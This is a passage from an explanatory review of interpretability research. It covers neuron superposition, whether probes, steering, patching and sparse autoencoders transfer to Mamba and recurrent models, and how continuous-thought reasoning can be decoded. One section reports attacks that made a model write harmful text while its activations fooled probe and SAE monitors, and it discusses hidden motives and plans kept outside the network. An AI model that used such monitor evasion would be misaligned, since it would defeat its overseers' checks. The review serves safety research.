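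Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the best-known evidence for superposition was misread. In Cammarata's account, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. These shares depend on how many weak activations one counts, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

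Cammarata found that almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after design changes that help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same. The changes made the network easier to interpret by accident, even though new architectures are usually discussed as a threat to interpretability.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could judge with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.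 Some neurons still had several unrelated functions.

The sparsity result came from one model, and a pseudonymous researcher soon checked others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, compared with 7.8 percent in Goodfire's model. But the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold, so explaining a larger model's prediction means accounting for far more neurons.

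Part of the disagreement comes from studying what makes a neuron fire instead of its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool and for a book of the Bible. It adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer, though it looks mixed if judged only by what makes it fire. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same in most layers.

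These findings favour neurons, but the researchers interpreted the outputs with the Jacobian lens, so they may not have counted contributions that the lens can't show. The test of whether neurons are clean therefore depends partly on the assumption about format.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that the camps could be reconciled if compression occurs in the residual stream but not in feed-forward neurons. The residual stream needs compression more because it carries everything the layers exchange, while superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The architecture makes this plausible because a feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives every neuron's axis a special role. No operation in the residual stream singles out an axis like this, so features there can lie in any direction.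 Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and trace circuits through them without a dictionary.

Some researchers do not share Cammarata's optimism. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Both can be right even if most neurons have a single function, because labelling the parts of a model does not explain how billions of them act together.

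The neuron results help most in designs that keep the feed-forward layers, such as looped transformers and diffusion models built on a transformer. They apply less directly to Mamba, whose original form merges the feed-forward layer into the recurrent block, and the audits did not cover the state that a recurrent model carries from token to token. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap found that chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because neurons need no extra training, they could provide a rough detector in the first weeks of a new architecture.

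### The argument that structure will not hold still

The proponents of an approach called MoSSAIC, for "management of AI risks in a substrate-sensitive manner", see a problem that no repair to a single tool would fix. By a substrate they mean roughly the programmable environment that implements a system. A cash register adds numbers, and it could do so in base ten or in binary, with gears or with chips. Their argument runs as follows:

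1. Mechanistic safety work assumes *fixity of structure*: as AI becomes more capable, its structural properties stay stable enough for the techniques that identify them to remain relevant.
2. It also assumes *reliability of extrapolation*: people can use those properties to make dependable claims about safety.
3. A network can realise one computation in many ways, so its structure can change while its behaviour stays the same.
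4. Future systems will have many occasions for such changes, from new architectures to models that modify themselves.
5. Safety claims that rest on today's structures are therefore unreliable for future systems.

Fixity of structure is false if it means that tools carry over unchanged, as Mamba shows. Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that Mamba's computation is mathematically equivalent to an implicit form of attention, but they had to rework the transformer tools to make use of this. The rework succeeded, however, which weakens MoSSAIC's argument. MoSSAIC compares a change of substrate to moving a program from an ordinary computer to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of simple cells that can in principle run any program. Knowing how the program works on one would be little help in debugging it on the other. Mamba and the transformer are much more alike than those two substrates. Developers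 train both by gradient descent on the same kind of text, and both have residual streams and an output matrix. A researcher who refits the tools for each new model needs only the weaker assumption that refitting will keep working and be quick enough.

Two experiments support the claim that a model can carry out the same computation in many ways. Bailey and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to a monitor. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, while several kinds of monitor, including probes and SAEs, detected almost none of them. Over 70 times, the researchers retrained a monitor on all earlier attacks and then found a new attack that evaded it. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla during a factual recall task, and later parts of the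 network typically restored about 70 percent of the original output.

Bailey's result shows that disguised activations exist, but an optimiser aimed directly at the monitor found them. Ordinary training doesn't optimise against the monitor unless developers train against it themselves. In McGrath's result, the compensation appeared without an adversary. The model was also trained without dropout, which switches off random units and would encourage backup routes, so the compensation seems to arise on its own.

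Both experiments used ordinary transformers, so they are good evidence that extrapolation is already unreliable, but poor evidence that a new architecture would make it less reliable. The premise about extrapolation is also too broad. If different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a search that finds nothing may have missed one of them, but a confirmed detection is still valid.

The premise about future change covers some cases that are much more likely than others. Agents already keep notes in external memory and call tools, so part of a plan may be outside the network, where a probe for planning can't detect it. Self-modifying systems are more speculative, but a hardware experiment gives some idea of how a machine-designed substrate could affect an audit. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The winning design depended on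 circuits that weren't connected to the path from input to output but affected their neighbours through electromagnetic coupling. Someone inspecting the wiring diagram would have dismissed them as irrelevant. Circuit discovery also relies on a diagram, the graph of operations that programmers wrote, though software leaves much less room than analogue hardware for effects outside the diagram.

### Why unlike networks might learn alike

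Training may find only a few of the many forms a computation can take. Universality is the hypothesis that independently trained networks tend towards the same solutions. In its weak form, networks share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but may encode them differently. In its strong form, their internal representations also converge. The strongest version is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on similar tasks approximate a common form that the task determines, and that how closely they approximate it depends on their size, architecture and data.

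If that were right, the concern raised in MoSSAIC would be much less serious, since a new architecture would learn representations similar to those in models already studied. The weak form has decent support, as researchers keep finding similar attention patterns, features and circuits across models and scales. Evidence for the strong form usually comes from scores that measure how similar two networks' representations are, but Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found these scores fragile.

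Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count shared representations and inductive biases among their reasons to expect such a theory. They observe that universal phenomena have appeared more often as the field has scaled up and converged on best practices. But if developers all use the same methods, their networks should resemble one another, and that resemblance is weak evidence about a network built with different methods. The theory they foresee would also describe broad statistics and average cases, so it could be entirely compatible with a hidden motive that acts on one input in a million.

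A more practical reply to MoSSAIC rests on what the methods require rather than on what networks learn. A probe needs activations and labels. Patching needs a computation that a researcher can interrupt and resume, and a dictionary needs a large sample of activations. Attribution methods also need gradients, which are available in any network trained by gradient descent. None of these requirements is specific to attention or even to language. Circuit analysis began with InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and moved to transformers later. Researchers have since adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses and knowledge editing to Mamba or RWKV, another recurrent design, with varying success.

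### Carrying over a method or a finding

In those adaptations, researchers transfer a method. They repeat a procedure on a new network, refit whatever needs fitting, and test the result there. Transferring a finding means relying on a conclusion from one network in another without repeating the work. Showing that a tool can be refitted doesn't justify this, though universality would in some cases.

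For example, someone who trains a probe to separate true statements from false ones in a transformer can train another on a state space model of any size. The direction the first probe found is useless in the second network, because the two networks don't share coordinates and their vectors may not even have the same number of dimensions. The general claim that some direction separates true from false statements might hold in both, and the second probe would test that. If the first probe missed 2 percent of lies, that figure applies only to that probe, that network and that set of lies.

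The history of superposition shows the risk of applying a finding too readily to other kinds of models. Researchers found confusing neurons in an image network, explained them by superposition, and then built much of the toolkit for language models on that explanation. If Cammarata is right, the original examples never supported it. Other arguments for superposition remain, at least in the residual stream, but researchers spent years on dictionaries before they checked single neurons again with better tools.

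Safety decisions depend most on error rates, which are also the easiest findings to carry over to a new model without noticing. A developer who switches to a looped model can refit last year's deception probe in an afternoon and will probably get good accuracy on the labelled examples. But the probe's alarm threshold, its rate of missed cases and the choice of layer to monitor all came from experiments on the old design. A looped model runs the same layer several times, so the developer also has to choose which pass to monitor. To measure the new error rates, the developer would have to plant known faults in the looped model and count the probe's errors again.

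## Do the tools carry over to state space and recurrent models?

Researchers tried to look inside recurrent networks before transformers existed. According to the history in Barez and colleagues, Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden states of a simple recurrent network in 1991 as it processed sentences word by word. Around 2015, researchers found single neurons in recurrent models that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths. Transformers then became the dominant design, and researchers developed most current tools for them. Recurrence returned in 2023 with Mamba, a state space model that predicts text about as well as a transformer of the same size. Researchers could then try those tools on a capable network without attention.

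### A memory of fixed size

A recurrent model reads one token at a time and carries a state, a fixed set of numbers, from each token to the next. It computes the new state from the old state and the current input, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, and reads its output from the new state. In Mamba the update is a weighted sum:

$$h_t = \bar A_t \odot h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The numbers in $\bar A_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old state is kept. $\bar B_t$ sets how much of the current input enters the state, and $C_t$ sets how much each entry of the state contributes to the output. All three depend on the current input, so the model can store a lot about a name and almost nothing about a comma. If an entry of $\bar A_t$ stays at 0.9, about 35 percent of a token's contribution to that entry of the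 state remains after ten steps, compared with about 0.1 percent if it stays at 0.5.

Each layer runs many of these updates in parallel, one per channel. Before the updates, a short convolution mixes each position's vector with the vectors of up to three earlier positions. The layer then adds its result to the residual stream. Mamba has no attention heads or separate feed-forward layers.

Mamba never computes a table of attention weights, though researchers can derive something similar by substituting the update into itself. The contribution of position $j$ to the output at position $t$ is

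$$C_t\,(\bar A_t \odot \bar A_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot \bar A_{j+1} \odot \bar B_j)\,x_j$$

The factor in front of $x_j$ acts as an attention weight, and these factors make up the implicit attention that Ali and colleagues identified. They are much harder to interpret than ordinary attention weights. They can be negative and need not sum to one, and every channel has its own set, with 1,536 channels per layer in the 130-million-parameter Mamba. Also, $x_j$ doesn't represent token $j$ alone, because the convolution has already mixed in its neighbours, so a large factor at one position may reflect the word before it.

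### Steering, lenses and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first broad test in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, using Mamba and RWKV. The tools mostly work on the residual stream and so needed little adaptation.

They began with steering vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and survival instinct. Steering changed the probability of the target answer by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same data. Steering barely changed sycophancy in either model. Among models with about 7 billion parameters, steering had less effect on some behaviours in RWKV than in the transformer Llama 2, but its effects in RWKV were steadier.

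The researchers also steered the recurrent state directly. They subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French" and added half the difference to RWKV's state once, just before its response. RWKV then wrote its story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had only a little more effect, probably because activations already feed into the state.

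The tuned lens also worked. At every layer it predicted the next token better than the logit lens, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. But these Mamba models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so at early layers the lens mostly returns the input, which could be mistaken for something the model had worked out.

In the experiment closest to a safety use, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba and the transformer BTLM to answer wrongly when the prompt contained "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. Logistic regression probes averaged an AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

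The average covers eleven very different tasks. The Mamba probe reached 0.97 on judging sentiment but was at chance on two of the arithmetic tasks. The transformer's probe did no better on those two, so the probes carried over to Mamba with their weaknesses. A second kind of detector, which flagged unusual activations without seeing any Bob examples, did slightly worse on Mamba (0.79) than on the transformer (0.84).

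### Names and facts in Mamba

None of those tools traces how Mamba computes an answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a circuit in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office, and Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone. The model should continue with "Lucas", and does so on about 96 percent of such prompts.

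Researchers had already studied a two-name version of this task in GPT-2 small, an early transformer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains that they traced it to "name-mover" attention heads that produce the right name and other heads that suppress the wrong one. Mamba has no attention heads, but patching still revealed a bottleneck at layer 39. In one test, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso stopped every layer from passing task-relevant information between positions, then restored layers one at a time, always needing layer 39 first, until accuracy reached about 90 percent.

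Layer 39's convolution moves each name forward by one position, so "Isaac" enters the state at the comma after it. For each name, the researchers averaged what enters the state at that later position. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's answer as intended more than 95 percent of the time. Someone who patched layer 39's state at the name itself, the natural place to look, would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the layer doesn't use names.

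Automatic circuit discovery also ran on Mamba with modest changes and produced a sparse graph that solved the task with 88 percent accuracy. The explanation is still partial, because the researchers don't know how earlier layers mark a repeated name, how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer, or why the shift exists.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) compared factual recall in Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. The study ran the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced the subject with Pelé, and then restored one activation at a time to see how much of the probability of "basketball" returned. In both models, the important activations were at the last subject token in early and middle layers, and at the last prompt token in late layers. The transformer's feed-forward layers had their effect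 at the subject token and not at the last prompt token, while no component of Mamba specialised in this way.

The researchers could still edit facts in Mamba using ROME, a method that inserts a fact by making a small change to a single weight matrix. A successful edit has to change the model's answer, hold when the question is rephrased and leave answers about similar subjects unchanged. On 2,000 test facts, edits to any of three matrices in a Mamba layer scored well across a range of early and middle layers. Mamba and Pythia were also similar in how simply they look up facts. For 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia, a single linear formula reproduced more than half of the model's answers.

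Attention knock-out, which cuts the link between two chosen positions in a transformer, transferred worst. Because of Mamba's convolution and the nonlinear step after it, the researchers could not cleanly remove what one position had received from another. Instead, they replaced a position's contribution with an average value, which cut that position off from every later one at once. The results resembled those for transformers but could not show what the final position in particular draws on.

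Sharma and colleagues suspect that the similarities come from reading text from start to finish. A model that reads this way can't recognise a subject until the end of its name, whatever the model's architecture. Their guess is reasonable, and if it is right, models that don't read in this order should show less similarity.

### Do the two architectures learn the same features?

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 24,576 dictionary entries each on every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74.

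For comparison, a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed gave 0.76, and a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia gave only 0.81. So the change of architecture lowered the similarity very little, and much of the mismatch came from the SAEs. Single neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no correspondence, so a neuron with one clear function in a transformer may have no match in Mamba.

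The closest matches were mostly features for simple things, such as a single word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A feature for deception would presumably be one of these, so the evidence of a match is weaker for the kind of feature that safety work most needs.

Wang and colleagues also traced induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. In a transformer, one attention head records at B that A came before it, and a second head finds this record when A reappears. In Mamba, the convolution in layer 17 combines A and B and writes them into the state one token after B. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same shift for names, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues could explain it.

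Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (September 2026) report much stronger agreement in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They matched features of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both features fired by the number on which at least one did. They classed 99.98 percent of Mamba's features as aligned with a Pythia feature.

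That figure means much less than it seems to. The researchers counted features as "aligned" if their overlap exceeded 0.35, a cut-off they chose after seeing the results. No feature exceeded 0.41, so even in the best pair, only one feature fired on 59 percent of the tokens where either did. The researchers also didn't compare these overlaps with those of randomly paired features. Two unrelated features that each fire on 52 percent of tokens would reach 0.35 by chance. SAE features should fire far less often than that, but if these did, the single-word features should have matched almost perfectly, as they did for Wang and colleagues. That no features matched closely suggests a problem with the dictionaries or the measure.

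The dictionaries also differed in size, with 32,768 entries for Pythia and 12,288 for Mamba. Pythia's larger dictionary offers more candidates for each match, which raises the best overlap, and Mamba's smaller one may merge unrelated patterns. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a Mamba feature that fires on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish title, while its closest Pythia feature fires only on line breaks after a time in a table. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces such mixtures, but acknowledge that dictionary size could also explain them. The 2024 study is still better evidence because it used dictionaries of equal size and included baselines.

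### Similar scores, different mechanisms

Two models with similar features may not compute the same way. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* by training small models of seven designs on one retrieval task. In a shortened version of the task, the model reads "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and then "C", and should answer "3". The letters in the pairs are keys, the digits are values, and the final letter is the query. The real task had 32 pairs.

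The researchers corrupted the relevant key, which ruined the answer, and then restored the correct activation at one position between the first and second layers. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the largest models of four designs assigned to the right answer.

| Design | Normal run | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
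| Based (convolution with linear attention) | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet (recurrent) | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The transformer's first layer records at the "3" that "C" came before it, and the second layer retrieves the answer from there. In Mamba, the answer has already reached the query by the end of the first layer. The scores of Based and Mamba differ by only eight points, but the two models store the crucial information in different places.

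Patching inside the layer showed that Mamba does pair keys with values before retrieval, but within a single layer and at the token just after the value. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the convolution moved the key's information to that token, and the state then handled retrieval. Patching between layers was too coarse to show this, so the results at first looked like evidence that Mamba doesn't use induction.

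In a second task, a random grammar generated strings in which related tokens could be any distance apart. Mamba models without the convolution had failed the first task completely, but they scored 93.4 percent on this one. Restoring the activation at the value now repaired most of the damage, so these models had learned the transformer's two-layer method. Removing the small convolution had changed the mechanism while the score stayed high. A circuit found in one version of Mamba may therefore be wrong for the next, and a benchmark score wouldn't reveal the change. Arora and colleagues studied only small models trained on artificial data, so nobody knows how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text.

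### Position stored as size

In the clearest failure of the standard tools, linear methods could not find information that the network held and used. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older recurrent design, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. A network with a state of only 64 numbers repeated 97 percent of sequences perfectly. A linear probe on that state recovered 1 percent, and a small nonlinear network used as a probe recovered 4 percent.

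The network uses the same direction for a symbol at every position and encodes the position in the size of the symbol's contribution. The first symbol contributes at full strength, and each later one contributes less than the one before. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network reads the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time.

For example, suppose there are two symbols, a and b, with directions at right angles, and three positions with strengths 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence "aba" gives a state with $1 + 0.16 = 1.16$ along a and 0.4 along b. The amount along a is larger, so the network outputs "a". That output returns as the next input, and the network subtracts 1 from the a direction, which leaves 0.16 along a and 0.4 along b. Now b is larger, so the second output is "b". Subtracting 0.4 from the b direction leaves only the 0.16 along a, so the third output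 is "a".

Now suppose that a researcher wants a linear probe to read the second symbol. These are the eight possible sequences, in order of the amount along a:

| Amount along a | Sequence | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bbb | b |
| 0.16 | bba | b |
| 0.4 | bab | a |
| 0.56 | baa | a |
| 1 | abb | b |
| 1.16 | aba | b |
| 1.4 | aab | a |
| 1.56 | aaa | a |

The amount along b is always 1.56 minus the amount along a, so it adds no information. A linear probe can only place one cut-off on the amount along a, and no single cut-off separates the rows marked a from those marked b. For the first symbol, any cut-off between 0.56 and 1 works, so a researcher who tested only that position would think the probe was fine.

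Ordinary patching failed too. The researchers searched for a separate set of directions for each position, so that they could swap one symbol between runs. In the 64-number network, this almost never produced the intended sequence. The edit that worked was

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}])$$

where $E$ holds a learned vector for each symbol and $s_j$ is a learned scale for position $j$. It succeeded 87 percent of the time. The researchers thought of it only after two linear hypotheses had failed and they noticed that the network's gates, which control how much new input enters, closed gradually as the sequence went on. An auditor who stopped at the linear probe would have reported that the state held almost no record of the sequence.

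The 64-number networks probably learn the onion because it needs only 30 directions, whereas thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many to separate easily in 64 dimensions. Networks with 512 or more numbers gave each position its own directions, and linear swaps then worked at least 91 percent of the time. Feedback also matters. When 64-number networks didn't receive their own outputs as input, they couldn't peel the onion and instead learned a representation from which a linear probe recovered 89 percent of sequences.

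This is strong evidence against the claim that networks store everything as directions, but weak evidence about large language models. An onion encoding works well for reading a list in order but poorly for looking up an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar encodings could arise in state space models and transformers, which also have to pack many features into limited space, but they tested only GRUs. Mamba has one of the ingredients, since repeated multiplication by numbers below one shrinks older contributions, but none of the Mamba experiments described here tested for an onion encoding.

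### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the tools transferred, in models that were small even when the studies appeared.

| Tool | Largest recurrent model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | RWKV, 7 billion parameters | Worked, with weaker effects on some behaviours |
| Tuned lens | RWKV, 3 billion | Worked |
| Linear probes | Mamba, 2.8 billion | About as good as on a transformer |
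| Patching and fact editing | Mamba, 2.8 billion | Worked |
| Cutting links between positions | Mamba, 2.8 billion | Only a coarse substitute |
| Circuit discovery | Mamba, 370 million | Partial circuit |
| SAE feature matching | Mamba, 130 million | Close for simple features |

Findings about where and how a model stores information carried over less reliably. Explanations based on attention heads have no direct counterpart in Mamba, the work of factual recall was divided differently among components, and information often sat one token later than expected.

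There is also reason to discount the successes, because the probes, the tuned lens and both SAE comparisons read the residual stream, which Mamba shares with transformers. Even the name swap in layer 39 edited what enters the state, so it doesn't show how the state keeps several names apart. The state is the new part of the architecture, and the GRU's linear probe failed there. Whatever the state holds must pass into the residual stream before it can affect the model's output, so a probe on the residual stream could still detect a hidden plan. But it might do so only when the model begins to act on the plan, so finding nothing before then would not be reassuring.

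Of these studies, the Bob and Alice experiment comes closest to an audit, but the researchers already knew what the fault was and had labelled examples for training their probes. None of the studies asked investigators to find an unknown motive planted in a recurrent model. The auditing agent failed that test in most runs on a transformer.

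## Can reasoning in hidden states be read?

Mamba carries a hidden state through the text, but like an ordinary transformer, it usually works through a long problem by writing out the steps. Other designs carry out steps in their activations instead. Coconut and CODI feed the network's last hidden state back in as the next input, instead of a token. Looped transformers such as Huginn and Ouro apply the same block of layers several times before they emit a token. Neither design leaves a written record of these steps, so anyone checking them has to decode them from the activations.

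### Thoughts that never become words

When an ordinary model writes a chain of thought, every step has to become a token before it can re-enter the first layer. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the vocabulary. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, had the model read the question as usual up to a special marker and then used its last hidden state directly as the next input. If the marker is at position $i$, the inputs up to a later position $t$ are

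$$E_t = [e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_{t-1}]$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of a token and $h$ is the last hidden state at a position. After a fixed number of these vectors, a second marker returns the model to words. Much more can get through this way. Choosing one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens passes on at most 16 bits, while the hidden state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers.

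Coconut's training starts with written solutions. It then replaces the first written step with continuous thoughts, later the first two, and so on until no written steps are left. The training loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to record the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict that text.

*CODI* (2025) also relies on written solutions but does not replace them gradually. It trains one model to do two tasks together, writing out its reasoning as the teacher and answering after producing only a few hidden-state vectors as the student. The loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's error, the student's error and a third term that pushes the student's hidden activation at one key token towards the teacher's. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back into the model.

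Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might state that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, among many irrelevant statements, and the model has to work out that Tom is a zhorpus. GPT-2 got 97 percent right when trained with Coconut and 77.5 percent when trained to write its reasoning. The researchers also switched the model back to words after a few thoughts and looked at its probabilities for the next category. They concluded that a thought can hold several paths at once and that the model narrows them down as it goes, much like a breadth-first search, which explores every branch of a tree one level at a time.

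### Does the model need its thoughts?

A decoded thought can explain an answer only if the answer depends on it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) therefore checked whether answers depended on the continuous thoughts before decoding them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B with both methods, using six continuous thoughts per problem. The problems came from two similar logic sets, ProsQA and PrOntoQA, and from GSM8k-Aug, a set of school arithmetic problems.

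In the early-stopping test, they measured how much of its reasoning the model needed before its answer stopped changing. They inserted the end marker after zero to five thoughts and compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six. They removed whole written steps instead for models that reason in words. The table gives the average percentage of the reasoning needed.

| Model | Arithmetic | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
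|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written reasoning | 99.3 | 97.7 | 47.1 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 69.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 53.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama, written reasoning | 90.6 | 74.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama, Coconut | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, CODI | 37.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts. This is a serious problem for the breadth-first account, because a search the model can skip isn't what produces its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that the model might still do some kind of search while it reads the question.

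Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA. It also beat a model that answers directly, but training explains much of that lead, because only Coconut was trained on worked solutions. To remove this advantage, the researchers trained models that could each answer directly, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts. On the logic puzzles, continuous thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. On arithmetic, they clearly helped only one of the four models, the GPT-2 version of CODI, which scored 27.8 percent without them, 33.7 percent with them and 37.2 percent with written reasoning. A model can apparently learn to depend on continuous thoughts during training without gaining much from them.

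### Reading a sum out of the vectors

For the decoding experiments, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept only the arithmetic problems, where the thoughts mattered. In one, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she spends solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus over a weekend. The reference solution is $10 \times 3 = 30$, then $5 \times 8 = 40$, then $30 + 40 = 70$.

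The GPT-2 version of Coconut answered 70. The researchers applied the output matrix to each hidden state in the latent phase, as the logit lens does, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens.

| Hidden state | Found among the top ten tokens | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 10 | Inputs to the first product |
| 2 | 30, in first place | First product |
| 3 | "whereas" and "plus" | Unclear |
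| 4 | 5 and 8 | Inputs to the second product |
| 5 | 40, in first place | Second product |
| 6 | 30 | First product again, ready for the sum |
| 7 | 70, in first place | Answer |

The model feeds the first six states back in as thoughts. The seventh is its output at the position of the last thought. The states look very much like a worked solution, except for the multiplication and addition signs, which these models rarely encode.

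People reading such lists by eye can find patterns they hope to see, so the researchers automated the search. Their program works backwards from the answer, checking that each number a step needs appears in the top ten tokens at an earlier position. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found the reference solution for 54 percent of correctly answered problems. This rose to 65 percent when other valid solutions counted, and to 93 percent when the program could also take numbers straight from the question. With both allowances, the other three models reached 65 to 71 percent.

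The last allowance matters a lot. In the crossword problem, the question contains all four starting numbers and a correct answer supplies the 70, so the program has to find only 30 and 40. Without the allowance, the rate for the other three models fell to between 8 and 17 percent. These models seem to store the results of steps but not the inputs.

As a check, the researchers searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions was found only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so the lists of ten tokens aren't broad enough to match just any solution. When a model answered wrongly, the program still found a correct solution in 24 to 36 percent of cases, usually alongside a wrong one that the model encoded more strongly.

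An auditor won't usually have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second program that works without it. The program takes the top number in each state, lists the ways to produce it from earlier numbers, and tests each guess by changing the question. If the second state holds the product of 10 and 3, giving Carmen 6 crosswords instead of 3 should change its 30 to 60. The program makes three such changes for each step. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found a complete solution for 93 percent of correct answers when at least one of the three changes had to give the predicted number, and for 67 percent when all three had to. It found complete solutions up to 62 percentage points less often for wrong answers, so a missing solution was a useful warning that the model had made a mistake.

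### Why a decoded step may not be a used one

These tests change the question but don't edit the vectors directly, so they can't show whether the model uses the numbers in its thoughts to answer. Suppose the model works out 30 and 40 while reading the question and copies them into its thoughts, but takes the originals from the question's positions when it answers. Changing the question to 6 crosswords would still change the 30 in the second state to 60 and the answer to 100. The same would happen if the model added up the numbers in its thoughts.

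To find out whether a model uses a thought, researchers have to edit it. If they replace the state holding 40 with one holding 50, a model that uses the thought should answer 80, and a model that ignores it should still answer 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite some evidence of this kind for CODI from earlier work on three-step problems. The third and fifth thoughts stored the two intermediate results, and patching confirmed that the model needed them. According to their summary of *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, the study of polynomials, CODI encoded the intermediate values in short chains but not the middle values of longer ones, and it computed the last step at the answer token, after the thoughts had ended.

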